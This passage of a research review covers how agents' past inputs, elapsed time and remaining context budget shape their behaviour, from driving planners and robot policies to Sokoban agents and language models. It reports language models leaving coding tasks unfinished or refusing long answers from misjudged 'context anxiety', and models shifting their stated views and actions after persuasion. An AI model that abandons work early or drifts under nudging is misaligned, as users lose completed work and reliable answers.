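Copying is hard to detect on recorded routes because a car's past path usually predicts where it is going. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop benchmark that keeps the past and changes the destination. They began with 3,888 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. Each scenario gives the planner one second of history. They then searched the lane map for other destinations that the car could have reached by turning, changing lanes or driving straight, and that were the same distance away as the recorded destination. This produced about 9,096 scenarios.

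The MTR planner learned by imitation to predict six possible paths. It reached the destination in 51.0% of the original scenarios and 20.6% of the expanded set. Choosing the path that ended nearest the destination at each step raised the rate on the expanded set to 30.8%.

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark to assess copying, but from the lower scores they infer only that the expanded set is more varied and harder than the original. The drop can't show that MTR copies, because MTR receives the traffic history and the map but not the destination. Its inputs are therefore identical in two scenarios that differ only in destination, and even a planner that didn't copy would fail at least one of them given those inputs. The benchmark is also the reverse of a history swap, because it keeps the history fixed and changes something that should alter the action. It tests whether the planner adapts,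 and a planner could pass while still depending on irrelevant parts of its past.

The researchers also trained a planner that combines MTR's features with reinforcement learning and does receive the destination. It completed 49.6% of the expanded set, but it collided in 22.3% of scenarios and left the road in 26.8%, compared with 15.6% and 8.9% for MTR with the nearest path. Most of the imitation planner's other failures were counted as "stuck", a category that also includes cars that drove safely to the wrong place.

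### Robot policies with longer histories

Many recent robot policies use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these policies still copy their past actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, which suggests copying. Older policies, which output a single best action, scored above 1. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, because the network's error on their actions was about 10 to 100 times its error on the expert's.

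Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies use their past actions too little, so they did the opposite of the adversary and trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. On four real-robot tasks that needed memory, policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies given history without this training scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

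In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the older problem persisted on a real two-armed robot. Its average success rate across four tasks was 14.4% with the current observation only, 12.8% with plain history and 31.8% with past-action reconstruction. In one task, the robot had to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. With plain history, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

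One study attributes the problem to poor coverage of possible histories in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and expert recordings contain few of the unusual ones that a robot produces when it makes mistakes. In a simulated password-entry task, the researchers trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information the task required. Its counts became more accurate on expert recordings but less accurate on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer sequences of actions helped. The most effective change was to keep only a few key past frames, such as the moment a drawer opens, selected by a separate vision-language model. Average success on the real robot rose to 53.6%.

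*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. They trained close to 200 policies with different amounts of data, network designs and history lengths, and found that plain long histories mostly worked with a suitable design and enough demonstrations. On a version of the marshmallow task with a different robot, a policy with 92 past frames had a high success rate after training on 100 demonstrations. Mark and colleagues also found that plain history caught up with their method on one task with enough data.

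With few demonstrations, long histories still lowered performance on some tasks. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this drop by varying the history length during training, so that the same policy had to work with short and long histories. Its success rate was 1.25 to 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, and the method didn't lower performance when data were plentiful. In one design, they also saw a familiar warning sign, with both error on held-out recordings and success falling as histories grew longer, though this result comes from a single training run.

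The three teams report different results from a common shortcut, training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it. Torne and colleagues report no loss of performance, Mark and colleagues report a substantial loss, and Agarwal and colleagues report a benefit on most of the tasks they tried. Training details like this may explain some of the conflicting reports about long histories.

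It is harder to tell whether the problem persists in large general-purpose robot models, because many of them don't take history as input. Torne and colleagues cite earlier findings that both specialist and generalist policies perform worse when given history. Agarwal and colleagues succeeded with policies that each learned one task, and their preferred design had about 150 million parameters, so their success may not carry over to large general-purpose models. Language models that continue their own earlier behavior raise a similar question, since they too learn from recorded sequences.

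### What a policy loses with its past actions

Preventing a policy from recovering its past actions stops it from copying them, but also from using them when the task requires it. In the marshmallow task, the bowl may already contain any number of marshmallows, so the robot can't tell from the current image how many handfuls it has added and has to remember. If training removes every trace of past actions from its memory, it can't tell whether to scoop again or press the button.

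Removing information about the previous action can also remove information the controller needs. When Wen and colleagues used an adversary to remove as much information about the previous action as it could, a four-legged robot's reward fell to 1,629, below the 1,750 of plain behavioral cloning. Keeping the information that the previous action shares with the next one raised the reward to 2,150. In the walker task, both versions did equally well, so the harm depends on the task. In Chuang and colleagues' driving tests, a controller that used only the memory features completed no drives, because those features had also lost information about the current scene.

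Leaving history out altogether has the same kind of drawback. Without history, Mark and colleagues' robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, and it pressed the button after a single handful. With key frames, the robot searched the drawers without going back to those it had checked. It still occasionally pressed the button too early, when the vision-language model misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful scoop. The designers also have to specify the key events for each task, which in effect means writing part of the intended summary φ by hand.

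## How agents come to act on elapsed time and remaining budget

An agent can act on how long it has been running, or on how much of its budget seems to be left, even if it has forgotten every event in its past. Sometimes it should, as when a player shoots because only five seconds remain. But some deadlines exist only in training, and an agent can also misjudge how much time or budget it has left. It may then abandon or rush a good plan when it has plenty of time.

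### Time limits added for convenience

Training code for reinforcement learning often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task has no natural end. Frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. They also change what the agent should do, because the best action under a fixed limit depends on the time left. Control theorists had long known this, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that it applies to these agents too, and found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it, even in popular benchmarks.

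Suppose a robot stands d squares from a reward of 10. Each step costs 1, and standing still costs nothing. If k steps remain before the episode stops, a robot that sets out for the reward earns

10 − d, if k ≥ d
−k, if k < d.

From four squares away, the robot earns 6 if it has at least four steps left. With three left, it would be penalized for three steps and get no reward, so it should stay where it is. The right action on a square therefore depends on the number of steps left, k, so a Markov description of the situation must include both the square and k.

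If the same time limit applies in deployment, the time left belongs in the intended summary φ, and designers can add it to the agent's inputs, as Pardo and colleagues did. In their simplest game, the agent starts in a state where waiting earns nothing. It can jump to a second state for a reward of 1, but it then loses 1 on every step until the episode ends. With ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine and jump on the last. An agent can learn this plan if it receives the remaining time as an input, but if it has no way to track time, it does best never to jump.

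Time pressure can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another game, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. The agent that was given the time left learned to choose based on that and its position, although a real driver's willingness to overtake shouldn't depend on when a simulator would have restarted. Agents that weren't given the time left learned a fixed probability of overtaking at each position, and these probabilities differed between training runs.

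### When the limit is hidden or disappears

An agent that can't see k can't distinguish between situations that require different actions. Suppose the robot is equally likely to have any number of steps left from 1 to 10. Setting out from four squares away earns 3.6 on average, so the robot always goes, even with one step left. From eight squares away it would lose 2.2 on average, so it never goes, even with ten steps left.

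Hiding the time limit can spoil training even when the best policy doesn't need a clock. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, and stopped each episode after three steps. An agent should walk to a goal if it starts within reach of one and stay put otherwise, so it can choose correctly from its position alone. But the agent without a clock always set out for the nearest goal. Its algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of a square partly from the estimated value of the next one, so the value of a goal spread from square to square, even to starting points more than three steps away.

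An agent with memory may be able to keep time for itself. If the time limit never varies, the number of steps taken determines the number left. Pardo and colleagues expect recurrent networks to partly make up for a missing clock, and they note that some observations, such as how far a robot has travelled, also reveal the time. Leaving the clock out of the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent ignores time. If the limit affects reward, training encourages a network with memory to count steps.

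Counting steps becomes a fault when the time limit is removed. Suppose the robot learned with a limit of 20 steps and now works without one. It reaches the square four steps from the reward after 5 steps in one run and after 18 in another. It heads for the reward in the first run and stays put in the second. Its designers wanted only its position to matter, so the two histories have the same φ. But they lead to opposite actions, so the total variation distance between the two policies is 1.

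One of Pardo and colleagues' examples is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With 300-step episodes and access to the time, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". This works well under the limit, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued. They also point out that if the starting position is fixed and the environment has no randomness, an optimal policy can depend on time alone. Such an agent could carry out a memorised sequence of actions without using what it observes, but one unexpected push would ruin the rest of the sequence.

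### Telling a cut-off from an ending

For tasks that should continue indefinitely, the remedy is to distinguish an episode that the training code cut off from one that truly ended, as when the robot falls. Many algorithms learn the value of a state by moving their estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. With r for the reward, s′ for the next state, v for the estimate and γ for the discount factor, the target should be

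r, at a true ending
r + γ v(s′), at every other step, including a cut-off.

Suppose the robot steps from four squares away to three, and the code then stops the episode. The value of being three squares away is 7, so without discounting the target should be −1 + 7 = 6, the same as at any other time. Code that treats the cut-off as an ending leaves out the 7 and uses −1. If this happens on one visit in ten, the estimate settles near 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.3. The size of the error also changes as the agent learns, because its behaviour determines where it is when the time limit is reached.

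Pardo and colleagues used the correct target to train an agent on Hopper with episodes of only 200 steps, and it kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. On the grid with two goals, the agent learned to head for the larger reward. The method needs reliable value estimates for states near the cut-off. If a short limit keeps the agent from reaching some of the states it will meet later, it has no good basis for estimating their value. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

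The correct target removes the incentive for an agent with memory to act on elapsed time, but the agent may still do so. In Wang and colleagues' matched games, old screens influenced the networks' value estimates even when the current screen contained enough information. An agent's use of a step count could persist through training in the same way.

### An agent that paces while it plans

Elapsed time can also matter because it lets a network compute more. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The board shows everything a player needs, so in principle no memory is necessary. Yet *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) reports that a recurrent agent sometimes returns to the same board and then acts differently.

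Their network has about 1.29 million parameters and three recurrent layers, which it runs three times per move. The agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. The board ends up unchanged, but the hidden state has been through several more rounds of computation. After merging overlapping loops, the researchers recorded 13,702 of them on levels of medium difficulty. Most began in the first five steps of a level.

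To find out what changes during a cycle, the researchers trained linear models, called probes, to read the agent's plan from its hidden state. For each square, a probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box from there, if at all. They scored these predictions with F1, a measure that falls with both missed and false predictions and is 100% when there are none. On hard levels, they compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes.

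| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in plan quality per step | 0.96% | 0.60% |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan then improved about 60% faster than usual. On its own, this is weak evidence that pacing helps, because the comparison matched steps by time but not by plan quality, and a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%.

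The experiments that changed the agent's behaviour are more convincing. The researchers gave the agent "thinking steps", in which it saw the same board again and its chosen moves had no effect. Six of these at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles and raised the success rate by 4.7%, although the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In another experiment, they replaced a cycle the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves. So in most cases the cycles served only to give the agent extra computation.

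Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the agent with an explicit option to wait. They penalised waiting less than moving, by as little as 0.05 per step compared with 0.1. As they reduced the penalty for waiting, the agent waited more, while the total number of steps it spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed about the same. An agent that walked in cycles by accident would have had no reason to replace them with waiting. The agent didn't replace all of its cycles, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small share of the cycles may be accidental.

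Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that a better plan in the hidden state leads to different moves. They studied a separately trained agent of the same design. When they held it still for five steps, its plan improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. They then edited the hidden state directly in levels built to offer a short and a long route. The edits marked the short route as one the agent would never take and pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% after edits of similar size in random directions. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

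### Why training rewards a wasted step

Each step reduces the Sokoban agent's reward by 0.1, so a two-step loop reduces it by 0.2. Finishing a level adds 10. The loop therefore increases expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points. The threshold is even lower if we count the penalties that build up on an unsolvable level until time runs out. Early in a level, a little more planning can easily improve the agent's chances by that much. On levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

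This doesn't contradict the theorem that some policy using only the current state does as well as any other. The theorem concerns which policies exist, regardless of how hard they are to compute. This network applies nine layers of computation per move, and on some boards that isn't enough to find a good plan. On those boards, its memory holds unfinished calculations as well as information about the past.

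Pacing still meets the definition of unintended history-dependence, since the agent acts differently on the same board. But a designer who removed it by clearing the hidden state at every step would probably get a worse player. Pacing also complicates testing, because an agent started on a mid-game board with an empty memory may play more hastily than it would have if it had reached that board by itself.

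### How dates and budgets reach a language model

A language model learns about time from its input. The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, may put today's date in the prompt or report how full the context window is. The length of the conversation is also a clue.

Designers often want a model to use the date, for example to work out whether a tax return is late, but the date should not affect how carefully the model works on a piece of code. An unwanted effect like this would be hard to notice because developers do most of their testing before release. Unless they put later dates in the prompt, every date in those tests comes before every date in actual use. A model that behaved differently after a certain day could then pass every test, just as the mail robot could learn a bad rule for a door it never used in training.

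Remaining context is a more immediate concern for agents on long tasks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes its experience in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to judge that its context window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", though the name needn't imply any feeling. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens (word fragments used to measure text length) it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't stop the behaviour, so Cognition repeated it at the end.

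Cognition's most effective fix was to turn on a context window of one million tokens but never let the agent use more than 200,000. The model then behaved normally. The fix increased how much room the model seemed to have without giving it any less to read. If a long text alone caused the hurry, a larger window should not have helped. However, Cognition published no measurements of the effect, and its account doesn't rule out other changes made during the rebuild as the cause.

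Anthropic, which develops Claude, saw the same behaviour in its own coding harness. Compaction did not solve the problem with Sonnet 4.5, but clearing the context entirely and starting a new agent with a written handover did. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early even without these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets no longer served a purpose. These are also engineers' observations without published rates, but they suggest that a limited context window does not necessarily cause the behaviour.

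Sonnet 4.5 itself matters less now, since Anthropic's *Context windows* lists it as deprecated, with a window of 200,000 tokens, while many newer Claude models have a million. A model with a larger window runs out of space less often, but it can still misjudge how much is left.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure context anxiety systematically. They had models write out every move of a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance and grows from 3 moves for two disks to 4,095 for twelve.

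The researchers gave six models 270 problems each and obtained 1,585 usable responses. Another language model then searched the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the reasoning contained such a statement, and to a lack of capability otherwise.

| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Average accuracy |
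|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

The shares vary widely, but they are a poor guide to which model is better at the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash has both the lowest share and the lowest accuracy. Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted Cognition's complaint, has the second-lowest share. The complaint and the puzzle results probably concern different behaviour. Cognition described a model that hurries near the apparent end of a long session, while the puzzle tests whether a model objects to writing one long answer.

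To estimate the cost of the worry, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted a regression:

accuracy = α + β × (worry detected) + model effect + disk effect + error

The model effect accounts for some models being better overall, and the disk effect accounts for some puzzles being harder. The estimate of β was −0.153, so responses that mentioned the worry were about 15 percentage points less accurate than expected for their model and disk count. Correct responses that mentioned the worry were 54% longer than correct responses that didn't.

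The regression can't show that worrying about length caused the failures. A model might remark on the length because its attempt is already going badly. The regression also assumes that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but going from five disks to eight lowered accuracy from 99% to 61% for o4-mini and from 93% to 22% for Gemini. If a model mentions length most often at the disk counts where it starts to fail, the regression can attribute some of the effect of difficulty to the worry.

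### Were the worries mistaken?

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Models overestimated the true number by about 24% in responses that expressed worry about token use, and underestimated it by 19% in responses that didn't.

However, they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, by showing it its own solution and asking it to count the tokens. That tests how well the model counts existing text, and the answer may differ from any forecast it made before deciding whether to continue. Early abandonment also fits poorly with their finding that incorrect responses with the worry used more tokens than those without it. A direct test would be to ask the model for the estimate first, or to give it a false figure for its remaining tokens and see whether it stops sooner.

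A model that said it couldn't write out the twelve-disk solution was also right, or nearly so. Each move takes about 25 tokens for a Claude model, so the solution needs about 102,000, well above the 64,000 that the researchers allowed. The other models need about 13 tokens per move, or 53,000 in total. This fits within the smallest limit, 60,000, but leaves fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning if reasoning counts towards the same limit.

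A second task avoids this problem. The models had to find the shortest path across a grid, and even the largest grids needed only about 24 short lines of output. Some responses still mentioned length, so models can express this worry when it is clearly unfounded, and those responses were again less accurate. But correct answers with the worry were shorter than those without it, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. The link between worry and wasted tokens may therefore be specific to that puzzle.

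The labels are uncertain too. Most of the results rely on a single judge model. When the researchers compared a panel of six judges with three human readers on 50 responses, agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.48. The panel also found worry in 21.2% of the responses where the humans found none. Gemini's share of 5.1% would be hard to explain if the error rate were that high on every model, so the judges may be more accurate on some models than others.

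### Training the worry away

Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning never mentioned the worry. They trained it on the reasoning but not on the final lists of moves. In one test, they trained on even numbers of disks and evaluated on odd numbers. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of correct solutions without removing those that mentioned the worry.

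| Task | Original model | Worry-free training | All correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Path on a 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

The rate of detected worry about running out of room fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on five-disk puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.34 on seven-disk puzzles. Training can therefore change how often a model's output mentions this worry, even on puzzle sizes it didn't train on.

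The gains in accuracy are smaller. Out of 30 problems at each disk count, the filtered model solved two more than the original at five disks and one more at seven. If worry had been the main reason for failure at seven disks, nearly halving it should have helped more. The filtered model does far better than the control at five disks, but mostly because the control became much worse than the original. Accuracy rose more on grid problems, even though training included none, but the control achieved most of that gain too. Filtering may also have selected reasoning that was better in other ways.

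### When models choose to compact

The clearest measurements of how models respond to a context budget are of what they do rather than what they say. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own history. In the main version of the experiment, the models had an indicator of how full the context was and an instruction to consider compacting only at 85%. The researchers then removed the instruction. For each model, they recorded how much of the budget was in use at the first compaction in each task, and took the median.

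| Model | Budget (tokens) | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128K | about 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K | almost never compacted | 16% |

The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the change. For Kimi, 29% of the budget is about 37,000 tokens, which leaves about 91,000 unused. The instruction specified how full the context should be before it affects what the agent does, a part of φ that the designers would otherwise have left to each model's defaults.

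Devoto and colleagues also apply the term "context anxiety" to early compaction, but a model may compact early without misjudging anything, since a shorter context takes less compute to process. In one comparison with a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi read 41% fewer tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness did so automatically, and it scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). Early compaction is more plausibly a fault at large budgets, where a summary can needlessly drop useful details. With 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. The larger of the two benchmarks has only 90 questions, so even an 8-point difference is uncertain.

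Opus 5.5 also resembled Sonnet 4.5 in its behavior. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually gave its final answer when warned about the limit, while the other models mostly compacted and carried on. Here the warning was real, and wrapping up is sensible for a model that doesn't use the compaction tool. But Opus 5.5 also scored below automatic compaction when budgets were small. Anthropic reported that early wrap-up had disappeared in Opus 4.5, which may be accurate for that model and harness but not for a later model in a different harness.

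Devoto and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that some models compact early because their training favoured short contexts. Kimi K3's developers, for example, penalised overly long rollouts during reinforcement learning, though Devoto and colleagues don't know in full how the four models were trained. If they are right, Kimi's early compaction has much the same origin as Hopper's final dive. A penalty on length during training would still be shaping what the agent does when it has plenty of context left.

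## How text a language model has read shifts its later answers and actions

Text a language model has read can change its later behaviour, independently of how much room is left in its context window. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a political book and then asks which side the model favours on gun control. The intended summary φ(h) for the second request is plausibly the question alone, but the book is still in the context and can change the answer.

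### Why earlier text affects later answers

A language model writes one token at a time and computes the probabilities for each token from all the text in its context window. If x is a question and c is the text before it, the model draws its answer y from a distribution p(y | x, c). Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Attention gives some tokens much more weight than others, but nothing in the design marks c as irrelevant to x, so the model can learn which earlier text to ignore only through training.

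Training mostly rewards a language model for using the text it has already read. The model first learns to predict documents, and earlier text in a document nearly always helps it predict what comes next. For instance, thirty pages of conservative argument are usually followed by more conservative argument. Later training rewards the model for following instructions and using documents from earlier in a conversation.

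The same conditioning allows in-context learning, where a model learns a task from its context without any change to its weights. For example, a model that has read three English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate a fourth.

### Asking the same question before and after

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, let text build up in the context, and then asked again. They call a difference between the two answers a change in belief, but they define it by the model's output, as a shift from p(y | x, ∅), where the context is empty, to p(y | x, c), where c is the accumulated text. They recorded which of two opposing statements the model chose, how strongly it agreed on a scale from 0 to 100, and what it did when it had to act.

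In some experiments, the added text was an argument with another model. The researchers used 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas, all chosen because the two models disagreed about them. In the first version, the models debated for ten rounds, each defending its own side. GPT-5 then switched to the opposite statement 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 24.4%. In a second version, one model tried to persuade the other with an assigned technique. GPT-5 switched 72.7% of the time when its opponent relied on facts and data.

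In other experiments, the models read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political texts to summarise it, without anyone trying to persuade them. Half the texts were conservative and half progressive. In a research version, an agent searched the web for material about the text and wrote a report. The models answered 51 political survey questions before and after, and used simulated tools in tasks designed to reveal a political position. The table shows how often their answers and actions changed.

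| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

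Some of these figures don't match the study's own results for individual texts, which average 10.4% for GPT-5's answers after reading and 32.5% for Grok 4's actions.

The average effects also varied widely between texts. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, but 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Conservative texts generally had more effect, probably because the models' first answers leaned progressive and had more room to move the other way. Answers changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents often keep only short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text enters the context.

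They also had the models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from four of the texts. For the two conservative texts, more reading generally changed more answers. For the two progressive ones, answers tended to change early or not at all. The persuasion experiments showed a similar difference in timing. Most changes in GPT-5's and Claude's stated answers came in the first few rounds, while changes in what they said they would do kept growing over longer conversations.

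To find out which parts of a text mattered, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey question. On a smaller set of ten questions, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 200 of these sentences removed. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than information about the topic. But Grok 4 changed 76.7% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, so a small amount of relevant text could have nearly the same effect. Removing 200 sentences from a long book also leaves most of its argument intact.

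### How much of the change is sampling noise

A model can give a different answer even if its context is exactly the same, because it samples each answer from a distribution. If it answers A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, two separate answers differ with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If a model choosing between A and B picks A 90% of the time both before and after reading the added text, a study that asked once before and once after would see the answer change 18% of the time, although the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero. If the probability of A is p before the text and q after it, the two answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Lowering the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a distance of 0.2, but the answers differ 34% of the time. Asking each question many times before and after would separate the text's effect from random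 variation.

Geng and colleagues report no repeated-sampling baseline, which would show how often a model's answers change by chance. They test whether each model's average shift after reading is greater than zero, but the share of changed answers can't be negative, so random variation alone could produce a positive result. The debate results are especially vulnerable to this problem, because questions on which two models disagree are more likely to be close calls for each of them.

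Still, noise is a poor explanation for GPT-5's results. If the added text has no effect, then p = q and the rate of change is 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, and it averages 50% only if the model is equally likely to give either answer on every question. GPT-5's rates were 54.7% after debate and 72.7% after persuasion, both above this limit.

For the political questions, the research results give a rough baseline for sampling noise, which should affect them too. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so most of its change after reading probably came from the text. By the same reasoning, noise could explain up to about 11 of Grok 4's 27 percentage points. The difference between reading and research is only 3.5 points for Gemini, 2.1 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, so most of the changes in their answers could be noise.

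After *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, Grok 4's ratings on the 0–100 scale moved more than 50 points away from its original positions on average, which is too large a change to attribute to sampling. After progressive texts, Grok 4 changed between 13.7% and 27.5% of its choices, but its average rating moved by little more than a point. Those changed choices may be mostly noise, or some ratings may have moved away from their original positions while others became more extreme, cancelling out in the average.

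The results for actions are harder to trust. Gemini changed between 23.1% and 33.3% of its actions after each of the 14 texts, and 23.6% on average after research. We would expect similar rates if it often acted differently on a second attempt, whatever it had read. Actions also don't always reflect opinions. In one task, a model had to approve or deny a border applicant who had no documents. The judge model treated a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official who wanted looser controls might also deny the application because the current rules require documents.

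### Telling revision from drift

A real change in a model's answer may still be a good one. If a user gives the model a strong argument about the question, that argument belongs in φ, and the model should take it into account. However, the persuasion results suggest that GPT-5 responded to more than good evidence. It changed its answer most often when its opponent used facts (72.7% of the time), but it still did so 64.4% of the time when the opponent mainly appealed to respected people who held the view.

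It is also unclear whether the changes on safety questions made the models worse. Claude often refused these requests, and Geng and colleagues say this made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. If so, some of GPT-5's shift was towards caution, which would be better for requests that really were harmful but worse for the rest.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, separate two causes of a change in belief. They call it revision if new evidence caused the change, and drift if the other party's nudging did. Their benchmark tests how models handle the changing beliefs of users, rather than changes in the models' own answers. It contains 2,400 histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations on health, politics, personal values or products. A schedule determines what happens from one conversation to the next:

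- the user's view stays the same
- the user receives new evidence and updates their view
- the user contradicts an earlier position
- no new evidence arrives, but the conversation tests whether the model nudges the user towards another view.

Human annotators score the user's views from −1 to 1 after each conversation, using a log of any new evidence. One of the benchmark's measures, Belief Revision Accuracy, then tests whether a model keeps up with a user who has changed their view because of evidence. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score for each such conversation is

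1 − (distance from the model's estimate to the user's new view) / (distance from the user's old view to the new one).

If evidence moves a user's view of a treatment from −0.6 to 0.2, a model that estimates the new view as 0 is off by 0.2. That error is a quarter of the 0.8 change, so the model scores 0.75. It would score 0 if its estimate had stayed at −0.6.

Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that those that adapted strongly to the user were bad at resisting drift, while those that stayed closer to the facts missed legitimate changes of view. The models are old and the users in the test follow a schedule, so we can't tell from the results how far a current model would sway a real person.

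The evidence log could also improve experiments like those of Geng and colleagues. Researchers could record what evidence entered the context between the two questions and count a changed answer as drift if none of that evidence was relevant. This would be fairly easy for an argument that only cites famous supporters, but much harder for a political book, which mixes evidence with rhetoric.

### Long coding sessions

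Text unrelated to a question can also change a model's answer to it. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, mostly software work. They copied the context at various points in each session, added an unrelated question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the model answered, so the questions could not affect the rest of the session.

One of the questions is about the model's favourite programming language. With a fresh context, models often reply that they don't have personal preferences. After a long coding session, a model may choose Python and explain why. Ding and colleagues call such changes persona drift, meaning a change in the style of the responses rather than in any underlying identity.

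The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

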